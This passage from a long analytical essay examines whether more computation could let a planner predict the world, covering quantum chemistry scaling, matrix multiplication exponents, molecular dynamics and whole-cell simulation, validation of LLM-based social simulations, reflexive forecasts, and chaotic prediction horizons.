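Garnet Chan, who also worked on the FeMo-cofactor calculation, had proposed a general rule two years earlier. Chemists rely on heuristics, methods with a good record but no guarantee. Chan conjectured that the cost of the right heuristic takes the form

cost = R × poly(L) × poly(1/ε)

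L is the size of the system, ε is the error the chemist will accept, and "poly" means that the amount of computation grows no faster than some fixed power. R is the number of starting states the chemist must try. For most molecules, one or two are enough. For the FeMo-cofactor there were 78,750 initial guesses, and if two such clusters interacted, there could be 6 billion combinations. Chan thinks that any exponential difficulty in chemistry probably lies in this search for a starting state.

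The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but thin. For water and nitrogen molecules in their normal shapes, the computation coupled cluster needed grew roughly as 1/ε^2, where ε is the error, so a tenfold smaller error takes about 100 times as much computation. When Chan pulled the two nitrogen atoms apart, the exponent rose as high as 7, so the same improvement takes 10 million times as much. At the longest distance, an exponential curve fitted slightly better than any power law. DMRG handled those stretched molecules without trouble, which supports the idea that some heuristic will work where another fails. Chan calls the set of examples very limited and admits to some optimism. There are few data on realistic systems that combine strongly interacting electrons with many weak corrections.

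Theorems about the worst case suggest much greater difficulty. Finding the best mean-field solution is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time on every instance. Finding the ground state of an arbitrary quantum system is QMA-hard, so even a quantum computer would probably need exponential time for some cases. The known hard cases resemble spin glasses, materials in which the magnetic interactions between atoms conflict, so no arrangement can satisfy them all.

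These results are compatible with Chan's conjecture because chemists rarely study such systems. Chan adds that if a ground state is that hard to find, a large piece of real matter may never reach it either. In that case, predicting how the material behaves doesn't require finding the ground state, although it might require knowing how the material formed. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* also notes that the theorems are about families of problems that grow without end, so no single molecule is "hard" in their sense. Solving a single molecule takes some fixed amount of computation, which may be enormous.

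Quantum computers may help less than people have hoped. The standard quantum algorithm has to start from a state that resembles the true one, and the weaker the resemblance, the more times it must be repeated. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* that a conventional method good enough to find such a state may be good enough to find the energy as well. They found no evidence of an exponential advantage across chemistry as a whole. Chan expects smaller speedups to be common, and these could be valuable to working chemists, for example if computing time grew with the second power of a system's size instead of the seventh.

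For the ordering claim, this means "impossible" is too strong a word for computing the energies of most molecules. It is safer to say that this takes a great deal of computation, but how much depends on scaling exponents that chemists have measured in only a few cases.

### What faster matrix multiplication changes

Better algorithms could lower the exponents in the ladder. Much of DFT's N^3 computing time goes to operations on matrices, which are tables of numbers. In theory, the time these operations take grows at the same rate as the time needed to multiply two matrices. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes n^3 multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen tried to prove that two-by-two matrices need eight multiplications and instead found a way to do it with seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Applying his method repeatedly to blocks within larger matrices lowers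 the exponent from 3 to 2.81. By 2024, further work had lowered it to about 2.371.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4. On November 24 it released a second paper with a proof that the exponent can't be lower. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the second argument and OpenAI's version of it for the proof checker Lean. The October proof showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) then each gave an explicit algorithm.

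If DFT's computing time grew as N^2.25 from the same one-minute starting point, titotal's calculation on 10,000 electrons would take 22 days instead of two years. But the starting point would change, because an exponent describes how computing time grows for very large matrices and leaves out a constant factor. That factor can be so large that the method saves no time at any size people use. Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing. Even Strassen's much simpler method gains little at moderate sizes, since five rounds only halve the number of multiplications and require extra additions.

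Besides the exponent, the November paper gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for multiplying two n-by-n matrices of any size. The Lean version covers the exponent but not this exact figure. If the figure is right, the minimum for n = 10,000 is 500 million, against a trillion for the schoolbook method, so no later algorithm for general matrices could reduce that count by more than a factor of 2,000. CCSD(T) also relies on matrix multiplication, but its exponent would fall by less, because its most demanding step computes about N^6 separate numbers and faster multiplication can't bring that step below N^6.

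Chemists can do better by exploiting the structure of matter. Electrons far apart in a molecule usually have little effect on each other, so a program can skip most of the terms that link them. Lee and colleagues describe a version of coupled cluster that does this. For chain-shaped hydrocarbon molecules, the computation it needed grew in proportion to their length, an exponent of 1 rather than 9/4, and the error per carbon atom stayed about the same. The method already runs on real computers, but it works less well when electrons influence one another over long distances.

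Even with these savings, the calculation has to be repeated many times. DFT is usually accurate enough for each arrangement of the atoms when predicting how tightly a drug binds to a protein, but the atoms move and the surrounding water matters. Chan estimates that such a prediction takes about 100 million calculations of energies and forces, so each must take less than a millisecond to finish in a day. At one minute each, they would take 190 years. Chemists who study moving molecules therefore mostly replace the Schrödinger equation with much faster formulas for the forces between atoms.

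## Molecular dynamics: from atoms to a living cell

Chemists call these faster formulas force fields. Molecular dynamics uses a force field to follow atoms as they move, and its basic loop is short:

1. Give every atom a starting position and velocity.
2. Calculate the force on each atom from the positions of the others.
3. Divide each force by the atom's mass to get its acceleration, and update the velocities.
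4. Let every atom move for about 2 femtoseconds. (A femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second.)
5. Return to step 2.

The time step has to be this short because a bond between hydrogen and a heavier atom vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds. With much longer steps the atoms overshoot, the errors add energy, and the simulated molecule flies apart.

A typical force field treats a chemical bond as a spring. If the bond has length r and preferred length r₀, its energy is

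k × (r − r₀)²

where k is the stiffness of the spring. Similar terms cover the angles between bonds and the twisting of a molecule around them. Two atoms with no bond between them have an energy of

A/r^12 − B/r^6 + C × q₁q₂/r

where r is now the distance between them. The first term stops atoms from overlapping, the second is a weak attraction, and the third comes from the atoms' electric charges, q₁ and q₂. C is a constant of nature. Chemists choose the other numbers beforehand to match experiments and quantum calculations.

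The computation for each step grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, N. This is a scaling exponent of about 1, compared with 3 for DFT and 7 for CCSD(T). A system of N atoms has about N²/2 pairs, but programs ignore the first two terms beyond about a nanometer (a billionth of a meter) because they shrink so quickly with distance. In water, an atom has roughly 420 others within that range, however large the system is. Electric forces reach further, so programs usually calculate the distant part on a grid, and the computation for this grows only slightly faster than N.

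Counting each pair once, a simulation calculates about 210 pairs per atom, and each pair takes a few tens of operations. That comes to several thousand FLOP per atom per step, so a range of 10^3 to 10^4 seems reasonable.

### Why more processors don't shorten a long run

More processors make it possible to simulate larger systems, because each can simulate one region of space and exchange information with the others. But Kutzner (2025) notes that the usual grid calculation for electric forces requires all the processes working on it to communicate with one another, which limits how much extra processors help.

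Time is harder to divide among processors. They can't start the thousandth step until the 999th is finished, because the forces depend on where the atoms have moved. Once each step runs as fast as the hardware allows, a run with twice as many steps takes twice as long, even with a million idle processors.

Many short runs can sometimes replace one long run. To estimate how often a drug molecule detaches from a protein, researchers can start thousands of runs from different arrangements and combine the results. But to start a run halfway through a cell's life, they would need to know what the cell looks like at that point, which is what they were running the simulation to find out.

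### Simulating every atom of a minimal cell

JCVI-syn3A is a bacterium that researchers created by cutting the genome of a species of *Mycoplasma* to about half its length. It has 493 genes, compared with several thousand in many bacteria, and is about 400 nanometers across. It still grows and divides about every 105 minutes. Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, built a model of the cell that represents more than six billion atoms, including those in the surrounding water.

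Suppose we wanted to follow all of those atoms through one cell cycle:

steps = 6,300 seconds / (2 × 10^−15 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^18

atom-steps = 3 × 10^18 × 6 × 10^9 ≈ 2 × 10^28

total computation ≈ 2 × 10^31 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP

At 10^26 FLOP each, that is between 200,000 and 2 million frontier training runs.

The running time is an even bigger problem. At a million steps a second, the run would take about 100,000 years. Anton 3, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research designed for molecular dynamics, reaches roughly that speed on systems of a few tens of thousands of atoms. Maintaining that speed with six billion atoms would be far harder.

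Faster chips alone won't close this gap. To finish in a year, the machine would have to complete a step every 10 trillionths of a second. Light travels only 3 millimeters in that time, so processors holding billions of atoms couldn't exchange the new positions quickly enough. A usable simulation of the whole cycle therefore has to take fewer steps.

Even then, the simulated cell would not have divided. A standard force field treats chemical bonds as springs that never break, so no molecule can turn into another. To divide, a real cell has to digest nutrients, copy its DNA and build new proteins, all of which involve making and breaking bonds. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of simulation covers only physical interactions among molecules that already exist.

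Adding chemical reactions would require quantum calculations or a force field trained on them. Chemistry World's *Molecular dynamics is at the point of simulating bulk matter* describes such force fields from around 2020 that handled up to 113 million atoms, but for at most a few nanoseconds. The estimate of 10^31 FLOP is therefore probably too low for simulating a living cell atom by atom.

### Replacing atoms with beads

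Coarse-graining replaces many small parts with fewer large ones. Stevens and colleagues used a force field called Martini, in which one bead stands for up to four heavy atoms and the hydrogens attached to them. Each water bead represents four water molecules. This reduced the cell model to 561 million beads, of which 239 million are water outside the cell.

Beads save computation because there are fewer particles to move and because the forces between them vary more smoothly, so the program can take longer steps. Stevens and colleagues estimate the combined speedup at about a thousandfold. Simulating a full cycle would still need as much computation as 200 to 2,000 training runs. It would also take about 10,000 years at a million steps a second, with the 20-femtosecond steps typical for Martini.

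Much of the model came from measurements. Stevens and colleagues took the number of copies of each protein from laboratory counts, and placed 503 ribosomes, which build proteins, close to where microscope images of frozen cells had shown them. The shapes of most proteins came from AlphaFold 2. The team could include only those smaller molecules involved in metabolism that already had a Martini model, which left out about 45% of the total number of these molecules.

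In 2023 the team could build this model cell but not simulate it, because GROMACS, the main program for Martini simulations, had problems with hundreds of millions of particles. They hoped to reach 10 to 100 microseconds "in the foreseeable future". Even 100 microseconds is one 63-millionth of the cell cycle. They expected the cell's contents to settle only locally in that time, so the results would still depend on the team's starting arrangement.

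Some of the software problems now have solutions. *Whole cell model to probe interactions at many distances and timescales* describes how programmers at BioExcel, a European center, raised GROMACS's limit from about 179 million particles to 1.4 billion. They then simulated a scaled-down version of the cell for 100 nanoseconds, though longer runs still have stability problems.

In *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, Westendorp, Stevens and colleagues (2026) built a model of the minimal cell at half its normal diameter from 87 million beads and ran it for one nanosecond. They did the same with a simplified mitochondrion, one of the compartments that supply energy in human and other complex cells. It had 985 million beads, far more than the full-size minimal cell would need, which suggests that the number of particles is no longer the main obstacle. But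 nobody seems to have published a run of the full-size minimal cell, and a nanosecond is about a six-trillionth of its cell cycle.

Westendorp and colleagues also tried to simulate a coronavirus inside a droplet of lung fluid, with every atom included. The model had about a billion atoms, and they couldn't run it because calculating the electric forces needed too much memory.

### A whole cell cycle in six days

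In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (March 2026), Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues simulated the same bacterium through its entire cycle, including growth, DNA copying and division. One run took six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, according to *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026). Over repeated runs, the average length of the simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real one.

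They managed this by using a different method for each kind of process. Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* lists four:

| Process | What the program follows |
|---|---|
| Metabolism, such as breaking down sugar | Concentrations, which rise and fall according to ordinary rate equations |
| Copying genes into RNA | Random events with given average rates, without positions |
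| Building proteins and breaking down RNA | Individual molecules that move around a three-dimensional grid and react when they meet |
| Movement and copying of the chromosome | A chain of beads that random kicks push around |

These parts exchange results throughout the run. For example, if metabolism produces too few of the building blocks of DNA, the chromosome copies itself more slowly. The grid's boxes are 10 nanometers wide, according to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*, so each can hold tens of thousands of atoms.

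The hybrid model saves computation mostly by leaving out how each reaction happens. Simulating every atom of an enzyme as it processes one molecule could take billions of steps or more. The hybrid model treats the same reaction as a single event and needs only its rate.

The simulations ran on Nvidia's A100 GPUs, which perform at most about 2 × 10^13 standard 32-bit operations a second. Two of them running for six days could do at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 10^12 times less than the low estimate for the atomic simulation. The research center behind the project reports that the team simulated 50 cells using 15,000 GPU-hours in total (QCB 2026). That is at most about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used in a frontier training run.

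This is strong evidence against any version of the second premise that relies only on how much computation it takes to simulate atoms. 10^26 FLOP would be enough to simulate about five million of these cell cycles, so a planner could compare thousands of interventions and simulate each more than a thousand times.

### How much did the simulation predict?

The two-minute agreement is less impressive as a forecast than it sounds, because the team used experiments to build and correct the model. Thornburg and colleagues constrained the cell's growth with microscope images. Yates reports that they repeatedly tested the simulation against experimental results and refined it. An earlier model of theirs, which ignored where molecules were in the cell, had already predicted a 97-minute cycle, according to Plenty of Room.

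The time the whole-cell simulation takes to copy the chromosome follows mostly from a measured copying speed. *Mycoplasma* bacteria copy DNA at about 100 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) a second, and *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, a follow-up study that takes its timeline from the 50 simulated cells, uses this speed. The minimal cell has 543,000 base pairs, and two copying machines work around the circular chromosome in opposite directions. At 100 base pairs a second each, they need about 45 minutes. In the simulation, copying took about 46. The match with experiment is still a useful check that the parts of the model work together.

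After the simulated cell copies its chromosome, an artificial force pushes the two copies apart, because biologists don't know what separates them in real cells of this species. In a real cell, several ribosomes can also read the same strand of RNA at once. The simulation leaves this out, so it makes too little of some large proteins.

Other models of this bacterium have filled gaps in similar ways. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* describes earlier reconstructions that fixed the ribosomes where experiments had found them. Such a model can show a realistic arrangement without explaining what produces it, so it can't predict how the arrangement would change if the cell's proteins changed.

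The hybrid model can still be useful for prediction. For example, a biologist can use it to follow the effects of slowing a known enzyme to half speed through metabolism, DNA copying and growth. The result may well be right, although it would need testing. Thornburg and colleagues also predict how much daughter cells differ from each other, which takes more than matching an average.

The effect of a new drug is harder to predict. The model doesn't represent atoms, so it can't work out which enzyme, if any, the drug binds to or how much it would slow the reaction. Someone has to supply that information from an experiment or another kind of calculation. The same is true of a mutation that changes a protein's shape.

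A faithful world model has to rank plans nobody has tried, and measurements are most likely to be missing for those plans. The minimal cell therefore requires a change to the second premise. Prediction can take very little compute for a well-studied system, but for a new intervention the planner may have to choose between an enormous calculation and a laboratory experiment, unless a learned model can supply the missing numbers.

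### Human cells, bodies and ecosystems

A typical human cell has about 60,000 times the volume of the minimal cell and takes about a day to divide. If the computation required by the hybrid method grew in proportion to volume and simulated time, simulating one human cell cycle would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or a fifth of a frontier training run. With 120,000 GPUs, each pair handling a region the size of the minimal cell, it would take about three months. This rough estimate may be far too optimistic, because a human cell has a more complicated structure and more than 10,000 times as much DNA. Still, computing power doesn't look like the main obstacle.

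The bigger problem is that nobody has the numbers to put into such a model. Even in the minimal cell, 91 genes had no known function when Stevens and colleagues built their model. The minimal cell's 452 kinds of protein can form about 100,000 pairs. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and 20,000 kinds of protein can form about 200 million pairs. Most pairs never interact, but someone has to find out which do, how strongly, and in which types of cell. *Virtual cells*, a review of the field, notes that modeling large networks of genes and proteins requires estimating many such parameters.

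Most structural models of entire cells still represent bacteria or similarly simple organisms, according to *Recent Progress in Modeling and Simulation of Biomolecular Crowding and Condensation*. Human cells contain compartments that the minimal cell lacks, such as mitochondria. Westendorp and colleagues' model of one mitochondrion represents over 10 billion atoms, more than the model of the entire minimal cell, and many human cells contain hundreds of mitochondria.

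A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells. At the rate above, simulating all of them for a day would take about 5 × 10^38 FLOP, as much compute as five trillion training runs. Modelers would have to coarse-grain again, this time replacing cells with pieces of tissue whose average behaviour they know. This can work well for blood flow or the spread of a drug through the body, but less well when the outcome depends on a few unusual cells, as with a cancer, which can start from a single cell.

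Biologists don't even have a complete list of the parts of an ecosystem. A handful of soil contains thousands of species of microbes, and most have never been grown in a laboratory. The species also eat, infect and compete with one another, and they evolve during the period a simulation would cover. Thornburg and colleagues could check their 50 simulated cells against a bacterium that grows in a dish and divides every 105 minutes. An ecologist testing a forecast for a rainforest has only that rainforest to check it against, and may have to wait decades for the result.

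## Simulating people and societies

Chemists at least know which equation they are trying to solve. Nobody has an equation for a person, so researchers who simulate societies have to decide how each person behaves and then watch what a population of such people does. Their usual tool is an agent-based model, a simulation of a society made of separate simulated people or organisations that act and interact. The modeler chooses the agents, a rule for each agent's behaviour, a network that determines who can affect whom, and an environment such as a city or a market. The program then repeats a short loop:

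1. Show each agent what it can observe, such as prices or its neighbors' choices.
2. Use the agent's rule to choose an action.
3. Carry out the actions, and update the environment and the network.
4. Record the results and return to step 1.

In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, households from two groups live on a grid, and a household moves if too few of its neighbors belong to its own group. Even if every household would be content with three of its eight neighbors belonging to its own group, the households tend to separate into large single-group blocks that none of them sought.

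In models like Schelling's, the researcher writes the rules by hand. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives a typical example, in which a simulated buyer buys some of a product if the price is at a certain level and the buyer's need has reached a threshold. Such rules take almost no computation, and anyone can inspect them. But this buyer can't react to a rumor or a new law unless the researcher wrote a rule for it.

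Since 2023 many researchers have used language models instead. The program describes a person and a situation in words, and the model outputs what that person does. This lets the simulation cover situations its programmers didn't plan for, but no one can read the rule that produced the output.

For simple problems, replacing a simulation's rules with language models changes the results little. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this in ten classic simulations, including Schelling's, and scored each run by how closely it matched the average of the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Fresh runs of the original rules scored 0.91 on average, and the three language models scored between 0.885 and 0.90. Finding out whether language models behave like people is much harder.

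### What it costs to simulate a society

For agents that run on a language model,

computation = people × steps × decisions per step × tokens per decision × FLOP per token × runs

A token is a word or part of a word. If each person has a fixed number of contacts, the computation grows in proportion to the population (a scaling exponent of 1). Each decision takes more computation when an agent has more contacts, because it has more messages to read. If everyone could interact with everyone else, the number of pairs would grow as the square of the population.

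Simulations take much longer to run when more of their interactions go through a language model. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) compares simulators of how information spreads online. On one dataset, a simulator that called the model several times per interaction spent about 13,000 seconds on model calls for each item it followed, while one that used the model only for selected users spent about 20 seconds. In *GenSim* (2024), a single round with 100,000 agents took between 50 minutes and more than four hours.

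The number of agents in these simulations can be misleading because they may not all be active at once. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) describes AgentSociety as a simulated city with over 10,000 agents. OASIS, a simulator of social media platforms, can hold up to a million, but it gives each simulated user a separate chance of being active in each hour of the day, so only some of them act in a given three-minute step (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

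Zhang and colleagues' SocioVerse2 includes a simulation of Chicago in which 19,235 agents represent 2.65 million residents, or about 138 residents each. Similar households in the same neighborhood share a call to the model. Fifteen steps took about 275,000 calls and 370 million tokens. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, it performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and the whole run would take roughly 7 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in a frontier training run.

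Smaller models reduce the computation further. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S2-MAS*, trained a compact model on household finances and used it to make 24 million choices for 12 million simulated households in just under four hours on 14 GPUs. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, simulated a billion agents by training a tiny network to imitate a language model's answers and using the network for most decisions.

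Suppose we wanted to simulate everyone on Earth for ten years, with one decision a day and 1,000 tokens per decision:

8 × 10^9 people × 3,650 days × 1,000 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10^27 FLOP

Simulating the world's population for a decade would take about as much compute as 60 frontier training runs. A cluster sustaining 10^19 FLOP/s would need 18 years, so the simulation would run slower than real time. The same cluster would need only a week to simulate the decade for a representative sample of 8 million people.

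In some ways these figures understate the computation needed, because people make more than one decision a day and a planner would need many runs. Even with the sample, a million runs would take as much computation as 60,000 training runs. Still, one run is feasible now, which is far from true of simulating every atom in a bacterium. Validity limits the simulation of societies more than computation does, because the runs would be of little use until someone could show that the simulated people do roughly what real people would.

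In principle, one could avoid guessing how people behave by simulating their brains. Published estimates for a single brain run from 10^11 to 10^43 FLOP/s. They vary with the level of detail simulated, and nobody knows how much detail is needed to reproduce a person's behaviour. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating neurons' electrical spikes would take about 10^18 FLOP/s and simulating individual molecules about 10^43. At 10^18, simulating 8 billion brains for ten years would take as much computation as 25 billion frontier training runs. Even at 10^11, it would take as much as 2,500 runs. Someone would also have to scan every brain, and small errors in the copies might grow.

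### How closely simulated people match real ones

In the best-known test, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans in 2024 for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched the person's answers about 69% of the time. When the people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

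But a model given only a person's age, sex, race and political views reached about 71% on the same scale. The simulations also did worse on economic games, in which people chose how to divide or invest real money.

In 2025, a team at Columbia University ran a harder test. It built "digital twins" of people who had each answered about 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The twins were about 75% accurate, but the correlation between their answers and those of the people they simulated was only about 0.2. Both figures can be true because people often give similar answers, so a twin that always gives the usual answer will be right most of the time, even if it captures nothing about how that person differs from others. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of those differences.

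Li and colleagues' household model has the same problem. It answered about 74.6% of new personal finance questions correctly, compared with 71.8% for always choosing the most common answer. A larger model in the same family forecast a year's spending for 1,060 real households, and its average forecast was almost 20% too low.

It is even harder to predict what people write. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, gave language models up to 29 of a person's past replies and asked them to write the next one. In one case, someone complained online about a pointless meeting, and the real user sympathized. A model trained on this task replied that the complainer should be grateful to have a job. The models were small, and more capable ones would probably do better, but no model has information about everything else that happened to the user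 that day and could have affected the reply.

Group averages are easier to predict than individual behavior, and many plans depend on them. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the match held for unpublished studies that the model could not have seen in training. Such predictions could help a planner choose between two public health messages. But survey experiments measure answers to questions, usually given within minutes, so predicting their results is much weaker evidence that a model could predict what a new law will do to a country over ten years.

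### Life outcomes and hit songs

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well anyone can predict how a person's life will go. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results in 2020, gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams then predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

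The scoring gave 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula with four variables did nearly as well as the best machine-learning models. Data on more families might have improved the predictions, since 4,000 is a small number for modern methods. But researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and found causes that the surveys had missed and others that came after the last survey.

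Some social outcomes are hard to predict even for someone who knows what everyone likes. In the Music Lab experiments, published in 2006, Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The researchers randomly split the others among eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

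All eight worlds started with the same songs and zero downloads, yet different songs became hits. One song that ranked 26th among people who chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. For most songs, though, chance early downloads attracted more listeners, whose downloads attracted others.

A good model of the participants could have estimated each song's odds of winning, but it could not have named the winner. Odds may be enough for a planner that cares about averages. They are less helpful when a plan depends on one outcome, such as which of several political movements takes over a government. They are also hard to check in a real society, because its history happens only once, whereas the experimenters ran eight worlds and could see how much the results varied.

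### The dispute over validation

This makes it difficult to tell whether a simulation of society is good or only looks convincing. Zhao and colleagues found that many researchers test their simulations by asking people whether the agents' conversations seem believable, or by checking that a familiar pattern appears. A simulation can pass both tests even if it produces its results by a different process than real people do. Zhao and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, though most people don't multiply that way. If a simulation gets the right result by the wrong process, there is no reason to trust its predictions of what would happen if a planner changed something.

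Li and Tao (2026) similarly object in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that an agent can sound exactly like a voter without deciding as that voter would. They add that laws, prices and the ranking of posts often shape an outcome more than anything people say to each other, so a network of talking agents may leave out the main cause. Few real histories are available to check a simulation against, and none exists for a plan nobody carried out.

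Zhang and colleagues carefully tested SocioVerse2's simulation of Chicago. They started from the 2010 census, when the city's index of segregation between Black and White residents was 0.835. The index is the share of either group that would have to move for the two to be spread evenly. They moved 15% of households at random, which lowered the index to 0.716, and then ran the simulation. The index rose to 0.782, a little over halfway back to its 2010 level. When they removed race from the prompts in a simulation of a smaller part of the city, the index fell instead.

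That is decent evidence that the agents capture something about why people move. But the team knew the target in advance and limited how many simulated households could move. Without those limits, the simulation produced more segregation than the census recorded. The same program can simulate a new transit line or housing policy, but those results can't be checked against census data because Chicago didn't adopt these changes in 2010.

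Small changes in how a researcher describes the agents can also have a large effect on the result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They described the same personality either in a paragraph or in a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The gap was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the layout of the agents' memories had little effect.

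Running a simulation more times would not reveal this kind of error. Guan and colleagues ran their billion-agent simulation of changing opinions five times, and the share of agents holding each opinion varied by less than a hundredth of a percent. The results would have been just as consistent if the language model that the simulation imitated was wrong about how people change their minds.

Ye and colleagues consider the objection that every scientific method is sensitive to some of the researcher's choices. They reply that other fields have developed routine checks for this, and that simulations with language models need them too. I think they are right, but such checks can only rule out unstable results, because a simulation could give the same answer under every wording and still be wrong about people.

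Some simulation results are more stable than others. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked language models whether to give money to a partner they knew nothing about. The share that gave rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, under the same model name. But a report that the partner had been selfish still reduced generosity. A planner that needs only the direction of an effect may therefore be able to rely on such simulations more than one that needs its size.

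Wu and Xiao also found that effects seen in a small group can vanish in a large one. In a simpler simulation with fixed rules, each victim of selfish behaviour told four others. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions that this gossip reached fell from 75% to 1.3%, and selfish agents went almost unpunished. A public record of everyone's behaviour restored the effect. Someone could have predicted this failure from the program's code alone, but no such code exists for real societies.

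### Cheap copies of expensive simulations

Itkin argues that much of the computation in these simulations is unnecessary. Most researchers want totals and averages, such as unemployment or the spread of an opinion. Itkin therefore asks a language model a few hundred to a few thousand questions, fits a formula with 2 to 12 adjustable numbers to its answers, and uses the formula for every agent. The questions cost a few dollars, and the simulation runs on a laptop.

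Replacing a population with a single average agent works best when all agents respond to the same public signal, such as the inflation rate. Their individual differences then average out, and the error shrinks with the square root of the population. If agents respond mainly to their neighbors or their own community, the average agent is a poor substitute, and the error can persist however many agents there are. Itkin can often correct this error by modeling each community separately.

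With this method, Itkin reproduced the main patterns of eight published simulations. In one of them, EconAgent, simulated households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. EconAgent had produced a Phillips curve, the tendency for inflation to be lower when unemployment is higher, with a correlation of −0.62. When the language model reasoned before answering, Itkin's version gave −0.73 or −0.66, depending on the wording of the questions. Without reasoning it gave −0.43 or +0.04, so the result depended heavily on whether the model reasoned first.

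EconAgent also reproduced Okun's law, the tendency for output to fall as unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.92. When Itkin replaced the households with agents that decided whether to work by the equivalent of a coin toss, the correlation became −0.998. Output in EconAgent depends almost entirely on how many agents work, so the law appears however the agents behave, and reproducing it is not evidence that they behave like people.

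Itkin's results further suggest that computation isn't the main obstacle to simulating a society. But the formulas that reduce the computation are fitted to a language model's answers, and the main tests compare them with other simulations. If the language model is wrong about how people would respond to a new tax, a formula that copies it perfectly will be wrong in the same way. Economists and epidemiologists can avoid this problem by fitting simple models directly to records of real societies, as long as people keep behaving as they did when the records were made.

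### People react to predictions

People often change their behaviour, particularly when someone acts on a prediction about them. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data can break down when a government tries to exploit them. A leading example was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. If a government accepts higher inflation to create jobs, workers and companies come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. A planner therefore has to predict how people will respond to the plan, which past data may not show.

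Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. A widely believed prediction that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. An election forecast can make the favorite's supporters stay home.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the forecaster allows for the reaction. Suppose a candidate would win 58% of the vote with no forecast, and loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. If the forecaster publishes 58%, the candidate gets 54%. The forecaster needs a number p that satisfies

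p = 58 − 0.5 × (p − 50)

If the forecaster publishes the solution, about 55.3%, the candidate gets that share of the vote. Such a number exists whenever the result changes smoothly with the forecast, but finding it also requires predicting how voters will react.

Keeping the forecast secret avoids this problem, but people can still see what the planner does, guess what it will do next, and change their plans in response.

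## Limits that more computing does not remove

Even unlimited computing would not guarantee an accurate forecast, including when nobody hears the forecast and reacts to it. Small measurement errors can grow until they ruin the forecast, and the forecaster may never have observed some of the facts that matter.

### How far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, the gap between two nearly identical starting points typically grows by a constant factor in each unit of time, so after time t an initial error d₀ becomes

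d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches D, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting d(t) equal to D and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) × ln(D / d₀)

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every day, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the horizon by 3.3 days, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely extends it by 10. More computing doesn't change the rate at which errors grow (λ), which is a property of the system, or the initial measurement error (d₀), which depends on the instruments.

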